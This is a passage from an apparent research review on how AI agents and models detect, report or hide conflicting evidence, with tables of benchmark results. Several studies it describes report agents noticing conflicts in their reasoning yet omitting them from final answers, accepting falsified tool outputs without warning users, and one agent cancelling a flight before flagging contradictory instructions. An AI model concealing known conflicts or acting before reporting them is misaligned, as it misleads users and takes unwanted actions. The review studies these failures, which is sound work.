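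Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of CLUE, examined whole runs for this failure in *Accurate but Not Humble*. They tested five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5 (GPT-5.2 according to an appendix), Nemotron-ToolOrchestra with an 8-billion-parameter model, and Qwen-Agent with Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B.

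### Supplied conflicts and conflicts met during the work

In the first setting, the researchers paired each question with two passages that gave contradictory answers. In the matched control, both passages gave the correct answer. The questions came from WikiContradict and ConflictQA, a dataset Xie and colleagues built. The researchers kept only questions that a model answered the same way twice from memory, once freely and once from a list of options. Sonnet 4.6 gave no usable answer to any of 500 questions, so Claude Code has no results in this setting. A model that capable must know some of the answers, so the procedure itself probably failed.

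In the second setting, conflicts could arise while the agent worked. The tasks came from GAIA (varied assistant tasks), MoNaCo (questions that draw on dozens of documents) and BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online). The researchers first asked each model to answer from memory, then asked whether it stood by its answer. If it stood by a wrong answer, they added the question to the conflict set, because accurate evidence would contradict that answer.

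The controls were different questions, which the model was confidently right about or had no firm belief on, so any difference between the two sets may come from the questions themselves. The labels also describe what the model believed beforehand, not what it found. An agent may have no conflict to notice because it never finds the right answer, or it may find two pages that disagree while working on a control question.

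### Identify, Solve and Escalate

Identify measures whether the agent recognised a problem before its final answer. GPT-5, acting as judge, reads the earlier turns. It flags a run if the agent named two pieces of evidence that disagree, said that evidence contradicted its own belief, or named a specific fact it could not find. The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that are in the conflict set) with recall (the share of conflict runs that are flagged):

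F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose there are five conflict questions and five controls, and the judge flags three conflict runs and one control run. Precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F1 is 0.67. If the judge flagged all ten runs, precision would be 0.50 and recall 1, and F1 would again be 0.67. An agent that reports problems in every run can therefore get the same F1 as a more selective one.

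Solve is the share of flagged runs in which the agent then made another tool call, never made exactly the same call twice, and finished before running out of turns. If the agent runs a new search and finishes in time in one of the three flagged conflict runs, answers immediately in another, and repeats an old search in the third, Solve is 1/3. Solve measures effort and doesn't show whether the agent resolved the conflict correctly.

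Escalate is the share of wrongly answered conflict questions for which the agent reports a specific conflict or names alternative answers in its final message. If the agent gets four of the five conflict questions wrong and says in one of those four final messages that sources disagree about a film's release year, Escalate is 25%. A general caution such as "please verify" does not count.

### What the agents reported

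All four configurations with results did far worse when the supplied passages conflicted.

| Agent | Accuracy, passages agree | Accuracy, passages conflict | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 39.0% | 3.0% | 68.0% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 58.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Qwen-Agent, 9B | 65.0% | 4.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen-Agent, 27B | 60.0% | 6.5% | 49.3% |

These falls of 36 to 61 points are suspiciously large, because an agent that picked a passage at random would be right about half the time if one of the two was correct. The scoring may explain part of the drop. When a question has several reference answers, the grading model's instructions require an answer to mention all of them. The accuracies in the table come from a separate text-matching rule, but if that rule was equally strict and both passages' answers were references, an agent that chose one side would always be marked wrong.

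The Identify rate was at most 3.9% in this setting, but the agents may still have noticed the conflict, because they could answer these questions in one step, leaving no earlier turn for the judge to read. The Escalate rate is more informative here, and it varied widely. Nemotron reported a conflict or an alternative in about two thirds of its wrong answers, whereas GPT-5 almost never did.

The next table gives results for the longer tasks. Accuracy is for the conflict set.

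| Agent and tasks | Conflict questions | Accuracy | Identify | Solve | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, GAIA | 93 | 16.1% | 57.3% | 16.3% | 22.8% |
| Claude Code, GAIA | 11 | 81.8% | 22.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenHands, GAIA | 49 | 51.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-Agent 9B, GAIA | 11 | 63.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-Agent 27B, GAIA | 13 | 53.8% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Nemotron, MoNaCo | 405 | 30.2% | 37.8% | 8.0% | 38.8% |
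| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 190 | 8.3% | 33.7% | 37.8% | 13.9% |
| Nemotron, BrowseComp | 940 | 8.3% | 32.2% | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 116 | 55.2% | 90.0% | 37.9% | 0% |

Claude Code on BrowseComp is the clearest case of an agent noticing conflicts but leaving them out of its final answer. Its Identify score was 90%, but it reported a conflict in none of its roughly 50 wrong answers. Its 50% Escalate rate on GAIA means little, because it got only two of the 11 conflict questions wrong. On MoNaCo, GPT-5 reported a conflict in 1.6% of its wrong answers and Qwen3.5-9B in 16.7%.

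GPT-5's score of zero for Identify on GAIA is harder to interpret because the judge can count only what appears in the recorded run, and OpenAI provides at most summaries of its models' reasoning.

Sun and colleagues conclude that more accurate agents tend to express less doubt when they are wrong. Across their combinations of agent and dataset, a fitted curve for Escalate falls from about 38% at low accuracy to below 10% at high accuracy. But the combinations also differ in task. Accuracy was lowest where the prompt already contained the opposing passages, which also made the conflict easiest to report. The trend therefore doesn't show that making an agent more accurate would make it less likely to express doubt when it is wrong.

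### Early mentions that don't reach the answer

The researchers measured when conflicts come up by recording when an agent first mentioned the correct answer in runs that ended wrongly, and its own mistaken belief in runs that ended correctly. Both first mentions were most common in the first 10% of the run.

An agent can mention the right answer without recognising a conflict, since it may be listing several guesses. It is also likely to mention early on what it already believes. The timing shows that many agents considered the relevant answer early, but not that they understood the conflict and later dropped it.

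Other work suggests that the early part of a run has a lasting influence. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a benchmark, DeepHalluBench, on which agents favoured evidence they encountered early or repeatedly. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked research agents for their confidence after the last search and again after the answer. Confidence after the last search was the better guide to uncertainty, so asking only at the end can miss useful information.

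### Asking agents to report conflicts

Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to each agent's instructions, asking it to consider whether the evidence could support another conclusion, name any disagreement in its reasoning and state any remaining uncertainty in the final answer. The agent still had to answer. The table shows some of the effects on the longer tasks.

| Agent and tasks | Escalate | Accuracy, conflict set | Accuracy, controls |
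|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, MoNaCo | 1.6% → 60.7% | 30.1% → 23.2% | 50.2% → 37.3% |
| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 13.9% → 60.8% | 8.3% → 3.7% | 14.0% → 7.8% |
| Qwen-Agent 9B, MoNaCo | 16.7% → 44.9% | 26.9% → 25.9% | 42.4% → 29.5% |
| OpenHands, BrowseComp | about 3% → 30.8% | 29.4% → 23.5% | 28.3% → 21.0% |
| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 0% → 3.9% | 55.2% → 56.0% | 44.0% → 48.0% |
| OpenHands, GAIA | 0% → 17.4% | 51.0% → 53.1% | 65.4% → 62.8% |

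The large gains on MoNaCo show that these agents can report conflicts when told to, so their failure to do so without the prompt was not simply a lack of ability. However, the prompt had little effect on Claude Code on BrowseComp, even though that combination had the highest Identify score without it.

The prompt often reduced accuracy, including on the controls. Some of the loss could come from automatic scoring, which may handle qualified answers badly. The researchers did not test whether the differences between prompted and unprompted runs were statistically significant. Some figures may also be wrong. Nemotron's Escalate rate on MoNaCo is reported as 38.8% both with and without the prompt, although its accuracy fell from 30.2% to 11.1%.

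The researchers calculated Escalate only for the conflict set, so the gains could reflect general caution. Running the supplied-conflict test with the same prompt and counting reports of a conflict in both conditions would show whether they do.

### Correct answers can hide conflicts too

Escalate leaves out correct answers, so an agent that finds five sources on each side, guesses correctly and mentions only one side is not penalized, even though it gives the user a misleading picture of the evidence.

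Training that rewards only correct answers also doesn't account for how the agent used its evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four runs that all correctly answer "1945". One cites independent sources, another cites three copies of the same source, a third ignores conflicting evidence and a fourth cites that evidence as support. A reward based only on the answer gives all four full marks. The researchers also audited 256 runs of Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant whose answers had passed a correctness check. In 33.2%, the assistant cited several web addresses that traced back to one original source. The researchers' evaluation compares the answer with all the retrieved documents, so a correct answer can fail if it ignores a conflict.

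The answer format may also lower Escalate, because benchmarks often require only a name or number, and the judge always counts such an answer as silence.

The judge's labels are another source of error. Three people labelled 50 items for each measure, and they agreed on 76.0% of the Identify turns and 85.3% of the Escalate answers. GPT-5, the judge, matched their majority label on 70% and 72% respectively. Agreement is probably higher across the whole experiment, because the researchers chose a roughly balanced sample with deliberately difficult negative cases. Still, small differences between agents deserve little weight. *Task Matters* (2025) also warns that a model's own knowledge can bias its judgments when the evidence contradicts that knowledge. To limit this bias, Sun and colleagues hid the question from the judge of correctness.

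### Passing on a result the agent has questioned

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compare agents' reasoning with their warnings more directly in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They altered what tools returned to 14 models. In the search test, they rewrote the results to include false claims, such as that Olaf Scholz was still Germany's chancellor. In the code test, they changed the numerical output of programs that had run correctly.

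When the false answer was plausible, models adopted it in 68.0% of search cases. They also adopted 35.5% of the calculations that had been altered by 1% to 100%, sometimes with the sign reversed, even though they could solve 85.3% of the problems without a tool. In a smaller search test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the false answer about half the time.

When models adopted a false result in the search or code test, only 4.2% of their final answers warned the user. Without Muse Glimmer, which gave warnings in about half of such search cases, the figure was 1.5%. Failing to mention a known conflict is harder to defend than trusting a search result over memory, which can be reasonable, especially for facts that change.

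The models had often noticed a conflict. In the code test, two Qwen models mentioned one in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted the false number, and mentioned the correct number in 73% and 64% of those runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63% of the available reasoning summaries from search runs in which it adopted the false number, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. GPT-5.4-mini rarely mentioned a conflict, though its summaries may omit parts of its reasoning.

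Six models also adopted the altered calculations far more often when a tool returned them (40.2%) than when the user supplied them (1.8%). The two conditions differed in other ways, including access to the tool, so trust in tools may not fully explain the difference.

Yang and colleagues also tried instructing agents to report conflicts and explain their final answer. In the search test, adoption of the false answer fell only from 75.4% to 72.0%. This rate reflects only which answer the agents gave, so an agent could properly disclose the conflict and still count as adopting the false answer.

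### One-sided research reports

Deep-research systems are agents that search the web at length and write a report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and research systems with 303 questions, of which 168 concerned debated issues. A model labelled whether each relevant statement supported, opposed or was neutral towards the position implied by the question. A report counted as one-sided if it lacked either supporting or opposing statements. A one-sided report counted as overconfident if it also received the highest of five ratings for how confident it sounded.

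These are the results for the deep-research modes as of August 27, 2025:

| System | One-sided | One-sided and very confident |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 0% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 11.2% |

Reports with a cautious tone could evidently still be one-sided. Nearly all of Copilot's reports left out one side, though none of these received the highest confidence rating. Perplexity's ordinary search mode was also one-sided on more than 83% of the debate questions, but it sounded very confident in over 90% of its answers.

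The one-sidedness test is easier for long reports to pass, since one opposing sentence is enough. GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements, yet more than half failed. However, many questions, such as why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels, invited a one-sided answer. A report that lists reasons does what the user asked, even if a better one would challenge the premise.

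The audit also doesn't show whether a system found opposing sources and left them out or never searched for them. The confidence ratings correlated well with human ratings (r = 0.72 on 100 answers), but the audit had no matched questions on which the evidence agreed.

Later tests deliberately introduce conflicting evidence. *DRNoise* (2026) keeps the task and the accurate records fixed and adds one plausible document that directly states a conflicting answer. It finds that agents often fail to check the records when they have this easy answer. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gives agents fabricated files that contradict public evidence and checks whether their reports adopt the false claims. A report passes if it rejects a claim or calls the evidence conflicting, so a low adoption rate would not show how often agents told the user about the conflict.

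### When the report comes too late

Some agents also act on a user's behalf, and they need to tell the user about a conflict before acting. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail. In one task, the agent must confirm that a policy document is the approved 2024 version before writing a briefing. The file's metadata gives the year as 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. The agent passes only if it stops before writing the briefing and either tells the user about the discrepancy or asks what to do. It must also complete the matching task, in which the records agree, so an agent that refuses every task scores zero.

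Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, handled both halves correctly in 59.5% of pairs, averaged over eight kinds of problem, including conflicting evidence, missing details and tool failures. Some agents acted first and explained afterwards. In one case, an agent cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other, so the user had already lost their seat by the time the agent could report the contradiction.

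## Are models uncertain where people disagree?

Some questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, have no agreed answer, so researchers can't check a model's confidence against one. Instead, they ask several people to judge the same items and test whether models are less certain about the items people disagree about. In the studies so far, models choose "hard to say" more often on those items and also disagree more with one another. Results for the internal uncertainty of single models are mixed.

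### What a split among people can show

The standard in this comparison is how people's answers divide, not one correct answer. Suppose three of five people say that a passage supports a claim and two say that it refutes it. A model that gives "supports" a probability of 100% agrees with the majority, so a test of accuracy would count it as right. Total variation distance compares the model with all five people:

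distance = ½ × sum over answers of |share of people who chose the answer − model's probability for it|

The distance ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. Here it is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4, while a model that gave the two answers 60% and 40% would score 0.

Even if models were uncertain exactly where people disagree, that wouldn't show that both had the same reason. People may disagree because the evidence conflicts, the question is vague or someone misread it, while a model may be unsure because the topic is unfamiliar. Some disagreements are simply mistakes. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) reports that when people rechecked 1,749 fact-checking items, 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label.

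Disagreement among people also differs from conflict between documents. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (2021), Thorne, Glockner and colleagues turned questions from a search engine into claims, such as that sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. Annotators judged whether sections of Wikipedia supported each claim, refuted it or were neutral. In the resulting dataset, now called AmbiFC, annotators were split between "supports" and "neutral" in 20,366 cases, between "refutes" and "neutral" in 10,778, and between "supports" and "refutes" in only 6,248. They mostly disagreed about whether a section was evidence at all, not about whether it supported or refuted the claim.

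Conversely, 15% of the claims had both supporting and refuting sections, usually because the answer depended on place or time. The claim that the legal drinking age is 18, for example, is true in the UK but false in the US. Annotators could agree about each section even though the sections conflicted.

AmbiFC has five judgements for each section in which annotators found evidence, so it could be used to test whether models are less certain where people disagree. The 2021 study did not test this. It combined the judgements into one verdict, discarded the 5% with the most disagreement, and tested only RoBERTa, a language model from 2019.

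### Lawyers and models read the same court opinions

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, let models decline to take a side. They collected the majority opinion and the dissent from each of 110 US Supreme Court cases. Three annotators with legal training and ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered the same 14 questions about every opinion, such as whether its author interprets the law by its text or by its purpose. Options A and B described the two opposing views, and C meant "Unknown/Hard to Say".

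All ten models chose C more often when the three annotators split two to one than when all three agreed, and most often when all three gave different answers. They did so even though their instructions discouraged C, for example by telling them not to choose it just because the evidence was implicit.

However, the design alone produces part of this pattern. With only three options, if all three annotators chose different answers, one of them must have chosen C. A program that copied a randomly chosen annotator would therefore choose C for a third of these questions without detecting any disagreement. A stricter test would leave out every question on which an annotator chose C, then compare the questions on which all three agreed with those on which one disagreed.

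The instructions allowed option C both when an opinion contained no relevant evidence and when its evidence was balanced or contradictory. A rise in C could therefore mean that models noticed conflicting passages or that they found nothing relevant.

Zheng and colleagues then sorted the cases in which a model and an annotator gave different answers:

| Annotator's answer | Model's answer | Name in the study |
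|---|---|---|
| A or B | The opposite view | Opposite |
| A or B | C | Uncertain |
| C | A or B | Overconfident |

"Uncertain" was the most common type of mismatch on average and for seven of the ten models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that most mismatches may therefore reflect a reluctance to commit, which would make them fairly mild errors. But the most common of three types can make up less than half of the mismatches. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the most common type was the opposite view, so reluctance to commit isn't the main explanation for those models.

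The study also finds that models agreed least with annotators on some of the questions where annotators agreed least with each other. On whether an opinion favoured formal or substantive equality, pairs of annotators agreed 50.8% of the time, and models agreed with annotators 48.2% of the time. This is weaker evidence of shared difficulty than it seems, because no answer can match all three annotators when they disagree. If each annotator chose a different option, every possible answer would match exactly one of them.

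### Thirteen models and a coder set aside

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) avoids this limit. The three researchers took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and chose a yes-or-no question for each study, such as whether a text is about taxes. Each researcher coded every text separately, and 13 models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, followed the same written instructions.

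The researchers set one human coder aside and called a text clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They then measured how often each model agreed with the coder set aside, and repeated this for all three coders. The table gives averages for studies grouped by how reliably people coded them.

| Studies | Agreement with the coder, clear texts | Agreement with the coder, ambiguous texts |
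|---|---|---|
| Higher human reliability | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Lower human reliability | 0.81 | 0.65 |

If two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third must agree with one of them, so on ambiguous texts the coder set aside always holds the majority view. A score of 0.66 means that models chose the majority's answer about two thirds of the time, while guessing would match it half the time.

Nakamura and colleagues also measured how much the models disagreed with one another, using a quantity called Gini impurity:

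disagreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Disagreement among the models is calculated as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the 13 models that answered "yes". It is 0 if all of them agree and 0.5 if they divide evenly. One dissenting model gives 0.14, and two give 0.26. In the studies with higher human reliability, average disagreement was 0.075 on texts that all three people coded the same way and 0.250 on texts they coded differently. In the other studies, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239.

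These figures measure disagreement between models, not any single model's doubt. Eleven models could answer "yes" and two "no" even if each were certain. More direct evidence comes from tests in which, for most models, small changes to the wording of the prompt altered the answer more often on texts that divided people. Nakamura and colleagues also report that repeated runs of one model can help identify ambiguous texts. Both results concern how stable a model's answers are, not whether it tells the user it is unsure.

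Vague instructions are evidently one reason people and models struggle with the same texts. In a further experiment, the researchers rewrote the instructions for a task about an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement between people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with people also rose for most of the recent models, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64.

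The human coders were the study's authors and had seen the texts before, which may have inflated their improvement. This is a weaker explanation for the models' improvement, though two of the small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

The overlap appeared among 165 recruited online workers as well as in the authors' own coding. The workers disagreed more about the texts that divided the models most than about those that divided them least, with a difference in Gini impurity of 0.14.

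Ambiguity may not fully explain why models contradict one another. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) argues that truly ambiguous items should make all models uncertain, but the models it tested gave decisive, opposite answers. The same model also reversed its answer when an item was paraphrased without changing its meaning. These reversals are good evidence of unreliability, but confident disagreement between models is weaker evidence because people also disagree confidently about ambiguous material.

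### People can disagree without feeling unsure

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) measured people's disagreement and their confidence separately. Each of the 225 items had a sentence describing a photograph and a second sentence about the same scene. Five people judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. They later repeated the task with the photograph in place of its description.

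| How the five answers divided | Average confidence, text | Average confidence, photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 5.39 | 5.41 |
| 4–1 | 4.94 | 5.00 |
| 3–2 | 4.67 | 4.76 |
| 3–1–1 | 4.82 | 4.69 |
| 2–2–1 | 4.75 | 4.62 |

Confidence was highest on unanimous items, but it fell by less than one point even when the answers split three ways. The last two rows cover only 4 to 11 items each, so the differences between them mean little. Many splits were between people who were fairly sure of different answers.

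*We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) finds that individual annotators can recognise ambiguity, and that ambiguity explains much of the variation in their labels. The paper therefore argues against treating uncertainty about an item simply as disagreement between people.

A model's confidence could thus reflect either how many people agree on an answer or how sure individuals are of their own. When people split three to two on an item, 60% is a sensible estimate of the chance that another person would choose the majority's answer, but it understates how sure most of them felt of their own reading. A user who sees "60%" needs to know which of these it means.

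Models can sometimes estimate how much people disagree better than their own answers suggest. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two ways to predict how human labels would divide, across 120 experimental settings. Asking a model to state the division worked better than sampling its answers repeatedly and counting them, though sampling was better at predicting the majority label. A model's own answers may therefore vary little even when it can predict that people would disagree.

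Riedler and colleagues measured internal uncertainty in 13 open-weight models that can process images, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They ranked the items by the entropy of each model's probabilities for the three labels, then compared that ranking with two human rankings, one by how much people disagreed and one by how much they lacked confidence. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the order was the same, and 0 would mean there was no relationship. The median correlation was 0.235 for text and 0.147 for photographs.

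Five answers give only a rough estimate of how people in general would divide, which would lower the correlation even for a good model. The items were also a narrow group, since an earlier dataset had labelled them all neutral. By contrast, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies nine measures based on a model's probabilities that correlate especially strongly with disagreement in groups of people, but only on multiple-choice questions. How well internal uncertainty follows human disagreement seems to depend on the task and the measure.

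More evidence can increase disagreement. When people saw the photograph, they disagreed less on 63 items and more on 85. A photograph can settle a detail that its description leaves out, but it can also add details that people interpret differently.

People sometimes chose the same label both times but for different reasons. This happened in 157 of 850 pairs of explanations for items where the pattern of disagreement had changed. Two labels, including a person's and a model's, can therefore match even when the reasoning behind them differs.

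### Models that commit where the evidence is mixed

The ten models in the court study often declined to take a side, but models that check facts can be too ready to take one. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested such models on 150 claims that the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC labels as having conflicting evidence. The models could answer "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough information". The prompt explained when to use "conflicting", included three examples and told the models not to pick a side in such cases.

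A panel of three models still gave a one-sided verdict on 18.7% of the claims, and four newer models tested individually did so on 21.3% to 48.0%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people, with a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

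Xu found that the models gave one-sided verdicts about as often when the dataset said that evidence was lacking as when it said that evidence conflicted, so they may underuse both cautious labels. Failure to detect the conflict explains only part of the problem. When Xu asked in a fresh conversation whether the evidence was two-sided, two of the models answered yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly taken a side, but for less than 12% of the claims on which taking a side was correct. Like the research agents that mentioned a conflict only in their reasoning, these models could identify a disagreement that their final answer left out.

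However, the dataset gives each claim a single verdict and doesn't record how people divided. Xu began an independent check of the "conflicting" labels but did not complete it. Most careful readers might also take a side on some of the claims labeled "conflicting", as they might with face masks.

There is less evidence about stated confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people and a model judged which of two stories was more like a third and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The model rated its confidence 5 on most items, including some where people were unsure. On the items it rated 5, its answers matched people's 97.0% of the time when people had also given a 5, and less often when they were unsure.

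### How readers interpret a hedge

People also interpret expressions of doubt differently, so even a warranted hedge may not inform them. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested this with 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs, English with French, German or Japanese. Participants saw difficult geography questions, each with only the start of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves.

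The researchers separately asked models to answer exam questions with an expression of certainty or doubt. The next table combines the two parts for replies with strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure it is".

| Measure | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants relied on a strongly worded reply | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
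| Estimated risk (product of the two) | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |

The last row is a rough estimate because the two rates come from different questions and the participants never saw a complete answer. The models are also from 2024.

Counting a model's hedges does not show how much readers will rely on its answers. GPT-4o used weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese answers and about 4% of its English ones, but the same bilingual people relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. One likely reason is that such phrases are more common in ordinary Japanese, so readers take them less as a warning.

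Even native speakers don't fully agree on how certain a phrase sounds. When three people per language rated GPT-4o's expressions for certainty, their agreement ranged from 0.26 for Mandarin to 0.45 for English, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They disagreed most over whether a phrase was moderately or strongly certain.

Ignoring a hedge is a mistake only if the hedge helps predict whether the answer is correct. The two Llama models in the study were about equally accurate whether their wording was weak, moderate or strong, so readers would have lost nothing by ignoring their hedges. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording.

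Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain answers, which express neither doubt nor certainty, even more than on answers that express certainty. So if a model reads two pages that disagree about whether vaping is harmful and writes only "Vaping is harmful", many readers will probably trust that answer at least as much as one that begins "I'm certain".

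## Which methods make expressed doubt follow the evidence?

CLUE explains a model's doubt and ConflictScore feedback makes it answer again, but neither sets how confident the model should sound. Five methods from 2026 try to set that confidence by training the model, rewriting its answers or weighing its documents in a separate step. All five bring confidence closer to accuracy on average, but that doesn't show that doubt rises when evidence conflicts. Only one method's results include a clear comparison of agreeing and conflicting evidence on the same questions. In that comparison, doubt rose with conflict, but much less when the supplied facts contradicted one another than when they contradicted what the model knew.

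### Better calibration without conflicting documents

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used this to teach a model to state its confidence p, from 0 to 1, after each answer:

score = 2p − p² if the answer is right, −p² if it is wrong

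Stating an answer's actual chance of being right always gives the highest average score. For example, if an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.20.

On five sets of factual questions, training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.357 to 0.036. The share of wrong answers given with more than 50% confidence fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence figures takes less work, but it lowered ECE only to 0.166 and left 53% of wrong answers above 50% confidence. The trained model answered only about 27% of questions correctly, so training could have achieved much of this improvement by lowering the model's confidence in every answer. But training did more than that, because Guo and colleagues also report a wider gap in confidence between right and wrong answers.

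The researchers trained a second version of the model to write a marker meaning "uncertain" while it was still reasoning. A right answer scored 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer scored −2 without it and 0 with it. If the model has a probability q of being right, its average score is 3.5q with the marker and 7q − 2 without it, so using the marker scores higher when q is below about 57%. When the researchers used the marker, together with a check on the model's activations, to decide when to search for documents, they caught 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training.

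Both signals express doubt before the model has seen any documents. Searching only when the model stated low confidence raised accuracy to 41.6%, compared with 25.9% without searching and 28.4% when always searching. But the main experiments did not vary whether the retrieved documents agreed, so they don't show whether the model would become less confident after finding two opposing pages. Training with the scoring rule could in principle teach the model to do this, because the rule penalises overconfidence whatever the cause, but the training questions would have to include conflicting evidence.

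Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model unchanged and rewrite its answer. Despite the name, their method retrieves hedging phrases, not documents. The most effective version works in four steps:

1. The model answers the same question 20 times, and the share of answers with the most common meaning serves as its confidence.
2. A formula fitted to 30% of the questions in a dataset corrects that confidence to match accuracy.
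3. The system looks up phrases that convey the corrected level of confidence.
4. Another model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

Suppose 18 of the 20 answers agree, which gives a confidence of 90%, but answers with that much agreement are right only 70% of the time. The system would then look for phrases that express about 70% certainty.

Across three datasets, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59%. When Yeh and colleagues fitted the correction on one dataset and applied it to another, the reduction was 30% to 62%. They used three language models, which they had checked against human ratings, to measure how certain the wording sounded.

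Rewriting can only express doubt that is already reflected in the model's original confidence, because the correction gives the same result whenever that confidence is the same. If a model gives the same answer 18 times out of 20 both when its documents agree and when they conflict, the rewritten answers will sound equally certain. This is a realistic problem, since contradictions barely changed the models' repeated answers in most of the tests by Kim and colleagues.

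### Training on passages that contradict each other

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who did not develop ConflictScore, trained models on conflicting evidence. They first gave two small open models either one correct passage or the same passage with two others that supported a wrong answer. Average stated confidence was similar in both conditions, but calibration was much worse with the contradictory passages. Adding irrelevant passages to the correct one made the models more confident.

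The researchers therefore set three rules for how a model should respond:

- If the passages contradict one another, it should give the answer and confidence it would have given without them.
- If some passages are irrelevant, it should ignore them.
- If no passage helps, it should rely on what it already knows.

The first rule makes doubt follow conflict only when the model is unsure from memory. Suppose a model is 60% confident from memory and agreeing passages raise this to 95%. Under the rule, the model should return to 60% if the passages conflict, which matches Bayes' rule when the passages are equally reliable and cancel out. But a model that is 95% confident from memory should stay at 95%, so the user would see no added doubt. The rule also doesn't account for the quality of the sources. If an anonymous post contradicted a medical guideline, the model would return to its confidence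 from memory, just as it would if two anonymous posts contradicted each other. Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that the model can't reliably tell which outside evidence is correct.

To create training data, the researchers took questions from HotpotQA, many of which require facts from more than one article, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write misleading and irrelevant passages. The model being trained then answered each question several times, first judging whether each passage answered the question and whether the passages as a group pointed to one answer. The researchers kept responses that made these judgements correctly and applied the rules. From those, they chose the response whose confidence was closest to the outcome, counting a right answer as 100% and a wrong one as 0%. This left about 2,000 examples, divided equally between sets with contradictory passages, sets that mixed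 correct passages with unhelpful ones, and sets with no useful passage.

The table averages the results for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Prompt that states the rules | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence, without the judgements | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| NOVA | 0.296 | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues report an improvement of 10.9%, which is the absolute fall in ECE from 0.405 to 0.296. This is a relative reduction of 27%, but the remaining error is large.

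Stating the rules in the prompt lowered ECE but made confidence a slightly worse guide to which answers were right. That could happen if the models became more cautious about right and wrong answers alike. NOVA raised the AUROC of all four models, so it did more than make them cautious. Training on answers and confidence alone failed, which also suggests that the judgements about passages matter.

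These averages cover all three kinds of passage set. Liu and colleagues also found that NOVA's responses lowered ECE within each kind, including the contradictory one. But the untrained models were overconfident on every kind, so a model could also lower ECE by stating lower confidence everywhere. A better test would repeat their first experiment on the trained models and check whether average confidence now falls when contradictory passages are added to the correct one.

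### Weighing each document separately

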